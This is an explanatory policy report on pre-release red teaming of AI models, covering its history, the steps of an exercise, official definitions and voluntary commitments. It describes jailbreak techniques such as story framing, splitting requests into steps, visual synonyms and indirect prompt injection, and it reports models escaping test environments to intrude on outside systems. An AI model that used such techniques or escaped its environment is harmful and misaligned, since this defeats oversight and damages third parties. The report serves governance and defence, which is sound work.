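# Pre-release red teaming in AI governance: who asks for it, what counts as serious, and what the results must show

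## What a red team does and how AI policy came to ask for one

Red teaming is a way of testing something by attacking it. An organisation appoints people to act as its adversary and look for weaknesses in its plans, computers or products, so that it can fix them before a real adversary exploits them. In artificial intelligence the target is usually a model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, or the product around it. The testers try to draw out dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. They also try to get past the safeguards meant to prevent such help, such as refusal training, filters and account controls. Since 2023 governments have asked developers to do this before release, meaning before anyone outside the company can use the model. These requests vary in legal force and detail. Red teaming is much older than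 the requests, and its record is mixed.

### War games and tiger teams

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red teaming to the war games of the Prussian military in the early nineteenth century, and its American form to the simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government during the Cold War. The name dates from the 1960s. Red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States, so a red team was a group from one's own side playing the enemy. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recounts how cybersecurity professionals later borrowed the term and AI developers took it from them.

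The Pentagon had decades of experience with such teams by the time the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed their use in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). The board found that red teaming was seldom done well. Some teams did not take the assignment seriously, and members of the board's task force recalled that they had rarely received a clear objective when they served on one. Other teams lost their independence to the bureaucracy, or were so removed from decision-making that nobody used their findings. The board's example of a lasting success was a Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for ways an enemy might threaten American missile submarines. Its staff had steady funding, access to the details of the submarine programme and freedom to criticise. They answered to a senior official outside that programme's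 management who could order corrections.

The board's example of failure is a war game in May 1942 in which the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway. When the umpires ruled against the Japanese side, the presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, set their rulings aside. Someone also asked what the Japanese carriers would do if American carriers appeared on their flank. The vague reply suggested that no plan existed, and nobody made one before the battle, when American carriers did appear on the flank.

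In computer security, the US Air Force sent "tiger teams" in the 1970s to break into computers that their makers or users had proposed as safe enough for secret data. Schell, who took part as an Air Force officer, described the exercises in *Computer Security* (1979). The team worked as an ordinary user with limited access, and every time it found serious weaknesses within hours or days. One machine printed its password file when the testers simply asked for it by name. The best design they encountered was Multics, a Honeywell operating system. Honeywell corrected every flaw in the code that the team had reported, but the team broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had created. The Air Force published its evaluation of Multics in 1974, and *Thirty Years Later*, by Karger and Schell, reprints it with a commentary.

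Schell concluded that a red team can prove a weakness exists by exploiting it, but proves very little when its attacks fail. New testers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could, and an attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. He thought the greater danger would come later, when systems had improved enough for people to argue that a computer was secure because the tiger team had failed to break in. His remedy was a "security kernel", a small piece of software that controls all access to data and has a design that engineers can check against a mathematical proof. A language model has no such part. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can yet prove what it will never do, so AI developers rely heavily on the kind of test that Schell distrusted.

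### One exercise, step by step

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI organises a red-teaming exercise with outside testers. Other companies differ in the details, but the sequence of steps is a fair guide to their practice.

Red teaming starts with choosing a harm to test for. "Biology" is too vague to test, so the developer needs a threat model, which describes who might do what to whom with the AI model's help. One example is a person with no laboratory training who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen. The company's own staff usually make this choice, because they have seen the early test results and know where the new model is likely to be stronger. Outside experts may then broaden or refine the threat model.

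Which experts a red team needs depends on the harms it is testing for. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misinformation and bias mattered more. A biologist, for example, knows which questions to ask and can tell whether an answer would work or only sounds plausible. Ahmad and colleagues warn that as models improve, fewer people will know enough to judge the answers.

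The developer next decides which version of the model the testers get and through what interface. A programming interface lets them send prompts in bulk, while the consumer product lets them see what an ordinary user would see. The testers' instructions can be open-ended ("explore") or specify a domain, a threat model and a format for the findings.

The testers then attack the model, looking for a jailbreak, an input that makes it give help its safeguards should block. Working by hand, they rephrase a forbidden request, wrap it in a story or spread it over several harmless-looking steps. They can also have another AI model generate thousands of attacks and use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to pick out the answers that look harmful. OpenAI has used both methods, often by having people write the first prompts and software generate variations.

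Grading requires judgment. Each tester records the prompt, the answer, the type of harm and a rating (low, medium or high, for example), with reasons for the rating. Staff at the company then decide whether the answer breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Outside testers may disagree with the company about what is acceptable, and in this arrangement the company makes the final decision.

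The developer then repairs the flaws that the testers found. Testers of an early DALL-E system obtained sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before it deployed the system. The last step is to test again. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts modelled on the testers' own, and used a classifier to check that the system now refused or rewrote them. A company can easily rerun such a test on every new version, but it mostly catches old failures that return. A repair can also introduce a new flaw, as Honeywell found, so people have to attack the system again too. Even a thorough exercise goes out of date, because developers keep changing models after release.

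### What the model can do, and whether the safeguards hold

A red team can test what a model is able to do without safeguards, or whether its safeguards hold against someone trying to get past them. The results of these two tests are easy to confuse.

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 shows the difference. The system card (a developer's public report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) that accompanies the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares two versions. "GPT-4-early" followed instructions but had minimal safety measures, and OpenAI used it to describe the underlying risks. "GPT-4-launch" had further training to make it more helpful and less harmful. OpenAI left out the raw model, which had neither kind of training, because the experts had found it hard to use. Testers can miss an ability as easily when a model is hard to use as when it refuses requests. Drawing out everything a model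 can do, through tools, better prompts or further training, is a separate skill called elicitation. Ahmad and colleagues note that thorough elicitation may require deeper access than their red teamers usually receive.

Test results on a model's abilities and on its safeguards need to be read together. If a tester jailbreaks a model and gets a recipe that would fail in any laboratory, the safeguards have failed but there is little danger. If the model refuses every request, the safeguards have held against those testers, but the refusals don't show what a successful jailbreak would release. When a model has a dangerous ability, safety depends entirely on the safeguards, and the release decision depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place.

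### What red teaming is not

Developers and governments use several tests besides red teaming, and official texts sometimes don't distinguish between them. With a fixed benchmark, testers give every model the same questions and count the right answers. This is cheap, repeatable and allows comparison, but it can only catch problems the benchmark's makers anticipated. Ahmad and colleagues see human testers as most useful where no reliable benchmark exists yet. In an uplift study, researchers give some novices the model and others only ordinary resources such as web search, then compare how well the two groups do at a task. This is a more direct measure than any jailbreak of how much the model helps, but it takes far more time and money and tests only one task at a time.

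An audit of company procedure checks whether the company did what it had promised, including whether the tests took place, who saw the results and who approved the release. The auditor need not examine the model itself. A bug bounty offers a reward to any outsider who reports a genuine flaw. It brings in more people than a company could hire, but they choose what to look at, and many bounties cover products already on the market. Bounties and red teaming can overlap, since a company can run a bounty before release with selected participants, and Ahmad and colleagues count bounties as one setting in which red teaming can take place. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) treats audits and published documentation as complements to red teaming, which seems right because a company could pass an audit of its testing procedure even if its model were easy to jailbreak.

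### From company practice to government request

The idea of red teams for AI appeared in print well before any government asked for them. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed them, particularly for AI in cyber attack and defence and for the deliberate fooling of machine-learning systems. OpenAI began bringing in outside red teamers in 2022, with DALL-E 2.

GPT-4 made the practice widely known. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to attack it that month. More than 50 experts, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare, took part before its release in March 2023. They worked in rounds, trying new attacks as OpenAI added safeguards. OpenAI reported that without those safeguards, GPT-4 gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities than earlier models had. A preliminary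 test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, indicated that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources without human help.

OpenAI acknowledged the limits of its red teaming. Its testers came mostly from universities and industry and had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, which probably shaped the risks they looked for. OpenAI did not call the exercise comprehensive and conceded that many risks remained. In a footnote, it wrote that it was working towards clearer terminology than "red team", partly to avoid false assurances, but the term remained in use.

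In May 2023 the White House announced a public red-teaming exercise for that August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to the organisers' release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part, averaging over 70 messages each. They attacked models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes a game-style contest with challenges on false information, privacy and harm to society. Each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Contestants used words instead of code, as Michigan Public (2023) reported, so students could compete alongside professional hackers.

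In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House science office that the event had shown that external red teaming could work for AI at scale. The organisers were still analysing the results at the time. The event did show that organisers could bring in large numbers of people to attack models, and CyberScoop reported that it exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. But the models were already on the market, so the contest did not test red teaming before release, and 50 minutes is little time for an attack that takes expertise. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that participants in the 2024 edition worked on a single model and concentrated on how to report flaws properly.

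The first government requests came in 2023, the same year as the Las Vegas contest. In July, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included security testing by independent experts. In October, President Biden signed an executive order, since revoked, that defined AI red teaming and made it part of a proposed system of federal oversight. Opinion on red teaming was already divided by then. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports that some people see it as essential to responsible development, while others suspect it is "security theater", a performance that covers for reckless deployment.

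Which of the two a government gets depends on how it answers three questions. The first is who must test, including which developers, for which models, and whether their own staff will do or outsiders have to take part. The second is what makes a test serious, since the Navy's submarine programme and the Midway war game both counted as red teaming. The third is what the test must show before the developer may release the model. A review from NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, drew from Micah Zenko's book on red teams the lesson that they do no good as cover for a decision already made. A rule that requires a test but attaches no consequence to its result allows developers to use red teaming that way.

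## How official texts define red teaming and release

A government that wants developers to red-team a model before release has to define "red teaming" and "release". Companies, regulators and campaigners all use "red teaming" for finding problems in AI models, and *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes the term as having taken on a life of its own. Official definitions differ on whether testers must attack the model, whether they must be people, and how independent they must be. The official texts also impose their duties at different moments, so a test that counts as pre-release under one rule can be too late under another.

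### The American definitions

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed that October, defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" to find flaws in an AI system. The testing "often" takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developers. Dedicated teams "most often" perform it, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse.

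With those qualifiers, the definition firmly requires only that testing be structured and aim to find flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* notes that computer security definitions usually centre on imitating an attacker, whereas the order's definition covers more than security and does not necessarily require an attack. Under it, engineers who checked a hiring tool for racial bias with ordinary test cases could have called their work red teaming.

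The order used this definition in a reporting requirement. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Models with safeguards were still included, because the definition of a dual-use model depended on what the model could do without them.

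Companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. NIST had 270 days to write that guidance. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of "any" red-team testing they had conducted on four subjects:

- making biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use;
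- discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication.

Because of the word "any", the interim rule required companies to disclose tests but not to run them. A company that had never tested its model on biological weapons had no results to send. Companies also had to describe what they had done to improve their results, but the reporting provision did not require a model to achieve any particular result.

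President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) traces this change of direction through later federal policy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* still uses almost the same wording as the order for its working definition of red teaming.

The order had also told NIST to write a generative AI companion to its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. For that companion, AI 600-1, NIST consulted a public working group that concentrated on four subjects, including testing before deployment. Another NIST publication, AI 700-2, defines red teaming much more narrowly than the order does, as checking whether an application keeps to its guardrails when "human testers" attack it with hostile prompts or put it under stress. Because this definition covers only safeguards, it arguably excludes OpenAI's tests of what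 the early GPT-4 could do, which were red teaming in the order's sense.

### Europe, Japan and the standards bodies

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) uses the term "adversarial testing" without defining it. Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation a provider must keep, gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing.

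The Act's recitals explain its purposes and help courts interpret it, but create no duties of their own. Recital 114, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. A provider can therefore read the Act as allowing its own staff to do all the adversarial testing.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest official account. It defines red teaming as a way to check whether an organisation's countermeasures work "in terms of how attackers attack AI systems". It sets out 15 steps, from the decision to form a team, through risk scenarios and attacks, to a report, an improvement plan and a check that the improvements were made. The person who plans and conducts the attacks must be highly expert and independent of the manager responsible for developing or providing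 the system, but can work for the same company. That manager still helps set the scope and length of the exercise and monitors the release schedule.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. The shorter definitions don't address this, but the institute advises testers to decide beforehand what counts as success and how many times to repeat each attack. If an attack works on one attempt in 50, testers would need about 150 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. The institute still warns, as Schell does, that failed attacks do not prove a system safe.

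Companies are free to ignore the Japanese guide, which runs to dozens of pages. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that it has no penalties for the private sector. The European duty is enforceable but much shorter, at a few lines.

An international standard might eventually supply a common definition. In April 2025, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) registered a joint project on red teaming, TS 42119-7. Its planned scope covers all types of AI systems and includes terminology, attack vectors (the routes an attacker might take), methods for planning and running an exercise, and procedures for reporting findings. In August 2026, the German standards body DIN still listed the project as only an approved work item on its page *ISO/IEC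 AWI TS 42119-7*.

TS 42119-2, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in November 2025, applies the general standards for software testing to AI systems. TS 42119-8, a draft on assessing the quality and safety of systems that turn text prompts into text, treats red teaming as one method of assessment and builds on ISO/IEC's unfinished document on red teaming. For now, regulators can cite an ISO/IEC standard on testing AI but none devoted to red teaming.

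Five elements recur in these texts, though only the Japanese guide deals with all of them.

| Text | Adversarial aim | Structure | Controlled setting | Independence from the builders | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Usual, not required | Required | "Often" | None; "often" in collaboration with developers | Outside the definition, in a separate duty to report results |
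| NIST, AI 700-2 | Required | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | Required | Standardised protocols and tools | Not specified | Optional | Required |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Central | 15 steps | A choice of development, staging or live environment | From the product's manager | Logs, report and improvement plan |
| ISO/IEC, TS 42119-7, planned scope | Implied by "attack vectors" | Methods for planning and execution | Not specified | Not specified | Procedures for recording and reporting |

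Independence has the weakest support in these texts. The Defense Science Board considered it one of the main differences between red teams that worked and those that failed, yet the only text here that requires it is voluntary. The order's "controlled setting" is not a universal requirement, since the Japanese institute accepts testing on a live system that customers are already using.

### Four hard cases

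If a developer puts a fixed list of 500 harmful questions to its model and counts the refusals, NIST would class the exercise as "model testing", which uses a pre-defined set of prompts, rather than red teaming. The exercise could have counted as red teaming under the executive order, because it is structured and looks for flaws. In Europe it might serve as part of a model evaluation, but a provider would struggle to call it adversarial testing if nobody tried to get round the refusals.

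The narrower reading is better here because a developer can train a model to refuse the questions on a known list, but an attacker will also ask questions that aren't on it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes research in which a program that generated new test prompts exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets did.

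Official texts differ on whether a program that attacks a model without human supervision counts as red teaming. It does not meet the definition in AI 700-2, which specifies human testers. The Japanese guide allows attacks by automated tools and AI agents as well as manual ones, but a qualified person must still plan the exercise and analyse the results. The order and the AI Act do not require people to carry out the attacks.

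A definition that excluded software would leave out much of current practice, including OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to write attacks on DALL-E 3. But if any automated run counted, a developer could satisfy the rule with a weak program. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the usual measure, the share of attack prompts that succeed, varies from session to session and depends on which prompts the testers chose. A developer could report a reassuringly low rate because its program asked a banking chatbot questions unrelated to banking. Drawing on a study of red teaming on 100 products, they also report that human oversight remains indispensable.

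A weekend event for volunteers, like the 2023 contest in Las Vegas, fits most of the definitions well, because people attack the models, the organisers set the tasks and rules, and the volunteers do not work for the developers. The Japanese guide would require an expert to plan the attacks, but it also values participants from a wide range of cultural backgrounds. Europe's wording requires the testing to aim at systemic risks. A contest about false information and privacy could count as red teaming, yet a provider might learn nothing from it about a systemic risk such as biological weapons, however many people took part.

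A bounty that opens after release uses a method that counts as red teaming, but it comes too late to replace a pre-release test, though it can add to one. None of the definitions limits red teaming to the period before release. The Japanese institute recommends further rounds after updates, new threats or changes to a model's standing instructions, but says the first round should in principle come before release. Recital 114 similarly calls for evaluation "in particular" before a model first goes on the market.

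### When a model counts as released

The texts use at least four different triggers for "pre-release" red teaming. Under Executive Order 14110, the reporting duty began when a company was developing a covered model or had shown an intent to develop one, and it continued "on an ongoing basis". Neither that duty nor the order's definition of red teaming contains a release condition, but people have read one into the order. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), for example, quotes the order as calling for red-team tests "to ensure safety before public release".

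The European trigger is "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model in the European Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. American texts often refer to "deployment", the point at which people start using a system. Executive Order 14409, the 2026 order on voluntary government testing, uses "release to the public", and The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* reports that the government's review falls within the 30 days before release.

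Suppose a company finishes training a model in January. In February, its engineers begin using it to write code. In April, the company gives access to ten trusted partners in the United States, and in June it sells access to a bank in Frankfurt. It opens the model to everyone in August.

If deployment includes use by a company's own staff, a duty to test before deployment falls due in February. A duty to test before anyone outside the company gets the model falls due in April. The sale to the bank triggers the European rule in June, and public release follows in August. Red teaming in July would therefore be in time only for a rule tied to public release, and the American partners would already have been using an untested model for three months.

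The largest gap is use inside the company, because a rule that starts at market entry leaves the months of internal use to the company's judgment. Someone who wants help with a weapon generally needs access to the model, so a test before outsiders get access can address that danger in time. But a model could copy itself or attack a computer network while only employees are using it. The order's interim list included self-replication, and its reporting duty, despite its weaknesses, applied whether or not the company ever sold the model.

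A rule that counted all outside access as release, including access for trusted partners, would forbid the outside red teaming it was meant to encourage. The rule therefore needs an exception for testers, but a company could exploit the exception by calling its early customers testers. Drafters could limit it to people who have a contract to test the model and owe the company a report on what they find.

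It also matters whether a rule covers a model or a system. The Japanese guide covers products that rely on another company's model. A hospital's chatbot, for example, might send its questions to a model already on sale for a year. The chatbot still needs its own test before release, because a well-tested model does not make the whole product secure. An attacker might hide instructions in a document that the chatbot reads, a weakness that testers of the model alone would miss. Retraining or new standing instructions can also change how a product behaves long after its first release. A rule that refers only to the first placing on the market does not make clear whether the developer must then test again.

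### Is the term too loose to enforce?

By early 2024, critics were asking whether red teaming was concrete enough to support a regulation or worked better as a slogan. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that the field still has not agreed on the scope and structure of an exercise or on how to assess it. This matters for enforcement because, if a developer can satisfy the rule with a list of questions, a regulator has no grounds to object when the developer does only that.

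The same paper also objects, at odds with its first complaint, that AI companies attack finished models and neglect the decisions that came before them. The paper would extend red teaming to seven stages in a system's life, from inception to retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. At later stages, it would examine the data, the product's design and the people who use it. This is closer to the military tradition, in which a red team questions a plan before anyone carries it out, but it makes the term even broader. An inspector can check whether someone attacked a model in March and what they found, but would find it much harder to check whether managers had seriously questioned their own assumptions.

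The argument for a loose definition is that methods of attack change faster than laws. The Japanese institute notes that new attacks appear daily and that defences can become obsolete when models gain new abilities. For example, a filter that blocks forbidden words in typed text may miss the same words in a picture once the model can read images. A statute that listed the approved attacks of 2023 would have omitted many that developers now face. The AI Act refers to the "state of the art", so the required methods can change without an amendment.

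That argument justifies flexibility about techniques, but it does not justify leaving open whether anyone has to attack the model, whether the attackers answer to the product's manager, or which version they test. Requirements on these points would still make sense as attacks change. The Japanese guide already leaves the choice of tools and environments open while setting fixed expectations about independence and records. A legislator could make those expectations binding without prescribing methods.

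## Voluntary commitments to test before release

Governments first asked AI developers for voluntary commitments because they could get these much faster than laws. Since July 2023, developers have signed or endorsed several public statements about how they will test their models. None of these statements carries a penalty of its own, and the newest describes the testing in less detail than the oldest.

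### The White House commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises to the Biden administration, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, of which the first is to "internal and external red-teaming". The companies undertook to develop a red-teaming regime for every major public release of a new model within the commitments' scope, and to draw on independent experts for it. They would give "significant attention" to five areas:

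- biological, chemical and radiological weapons;
- cyber attack and defence;
- what a model can do with tools, including control of physical systems;
- the ability of a model to copy itself;
- harms to society, such as bias and discrimination.

They also promised to publish their red-teaming procedures and the results of any adversarial testing they used to judge whether a model was fit for deployment.

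Outsiders therefore had to take part, which is more than the EU AI Act requires. But the text does not specify how many outsiders, for how long or with what access, so a company could argue that giving one biologist access for a weekend was enough. It also does not describe a result that would make a model unfit for release, or provide for an inspection or a penalty if a company breaks its word. The White House called the commitments a first step towards "binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep to them until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

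Where the White House commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. A company could therefore release a model that matched GPT-4 without red-teaming it and still keep its commitments. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, including Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House changed the scope for that announcement. The commitments now covered models more powerful than the best their own developer had produced, which brought in companies that trailed the leaders. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

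### The Hiroshima code and its reports

In October 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies then chaired by Japan, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* for developers in any country. The code has no list of signatories. The G7 governments "call on" organisations to follow it, and companies, universities and public bodies may endorse it.

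The code asks for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures" and names red teaming as one possible method, so it requests external testing but leaves external red teaming optional. The tests should take place in secure environments at several points in a system's life, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". This wording covers both deployment, the usual American trigger, and placement on the market, the European one. Developers should also publish the results of the red teaming they used to decide whether a system could leave development.

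Much of the code's list of risks follows the White House text almost word for word. The G7 added nuclear weapons, models that train other models, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Under the code, testing should seek to ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", but each developer decides what is unreasonable.

Organisations face no penalty for ignoring the code, but the G7 promised monitoring. At its request, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) built a scheme in which organisations publish reports on how they follow the code. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD tested the scheme with 20 organisations in ten countries, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that pledged to join the first round. The scheme opened in February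 2025. *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports, and the total for the year was 25. The French trade publication Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called that a modest result for a project backed by the G7.

The OECD launched a simpler version with more tick-box questions in May 2026 and reported that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026). *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) records 31 reports submitted between June and September. That growth is little evidence about frontier models, though, because the OECD designed the new version to attract small firms and companies that only use AI developed by others.

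The organisations also describe themselves in these reports, and CADE notes that the OECD does not treat a listing as an endorsement or certification. EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, which reproduces an OECD announcement, summarises an analysis of the first reports. The analysis found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risk, including adversarial testing. It relies on what the organisations chose to write, so it is better evidence that they consider such testing respectable than that they do it well.

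### Seoul and the Chinese commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea held in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the large American developers alongside Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. xAI signed, though it had not signed the earlier White House commitments. More companies had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

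Red teaming appears only in the preamble, where the companies affirm that they will follow current best practice, including "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. The numbered commitments are less strict about involving outsiders. Companies will assess a model's risks before deploying it, and should consider results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate". They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks. A company could keep this last commitment by reporting that no outsiders take part, though that would not fit the preamble's commitment to external red-teaming.

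The Seoul commitments went further than the earlier texts by connecting the result of a test to the decision to release. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to deploy a model only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. However, the company both sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Companies are expected to seek input from "trusted actors", such as their home governments, but none of these actors has a veto. Companies also agreed to share with them the details that they could not safely publish.

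In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They too promised to test their models for safety, including by red teaming. The alliance is an industry body with no power to fine a member or block a release, so these promises, like the Western ones, depend on the companies' goodwill.

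### September 2026: embedded evaluators and the Accord

The next round of promises followed a series of accidents during testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The Hiroshima code had asked for "secure environments" three years earlier. These cases show that testing the hacking ability of a model that can use a computer can do real damage before anyone outside the company has access to the model.

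On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could in principle examine a model during training or while only employees are using it. Most of the earlier promises leave testing at those stages largely to the developer.

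How much the evaluators add will depend on whether they can choose what to test and report what they find. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which outside evaluators work without uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. Working inside the company gives evaluators better access but does not correct that imbalance, whereas the Navy's submarine red team had both access and independence.

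President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed in 2023, were not among them. The two-page text asks each company for four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

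1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models (whether they behave as their developers intend) "during training and deployment". The clause mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
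4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

None of the four clauses mentions red teaming or a test before release. The outsider's task is to assess the company's controls, which is more like auditing procedures than attacking the model. Suppose a company has a filter that blocks requests for help with nerve agents, and employees who review what it catches. An auditor can confirm that the filter is running and that the employees do their reviews, but only an attack on the model would reveal that the same request gets through when it is split into ten harmless-looking questions. An evaluator under the Accord may well try that attack, but a company could comply with the wording without asking for it.

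The Accord also doesn't include the 2023 promise to publish results, and the auditor's findings go to the board committee instead. But five of the six companies had signed the 2023 commitments, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody rescinded them when the Biden administration's executive order was revoked. On paper, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI are still committed to red teaming with independent experts and publishing a report on the findings. xAI, the sixth, made no such promise to the White House, although it affirmed external red teaming in Seoul.

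Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. The Accord's four clauses set no date by which a company must have an auditor. By contrast, an executive order Trump signed the same day gave federal agencies 60 days to propose a definition of "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. The expansion of outside testing that NPR reports at Anthropic and OpenAI began before the signing.

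### What companies did after signing

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of any of these promises, examining the oldest set, the eight White House commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on every one. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, published by December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole group settled the rest.

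The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. On red teaming the average was lower, at 35%. There were three indicators:

| Red-teaming indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Internal red teaming | 7 |
| External red teaming | 8 |
| Coverage of all the risk areas in the commitment | 2 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |

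Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce scored zero on all three. Inflection's score is surprising because the company was one of the original seven and publicly championed such promises. Its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* praised the code for extending the White House commitments beyond the United States.

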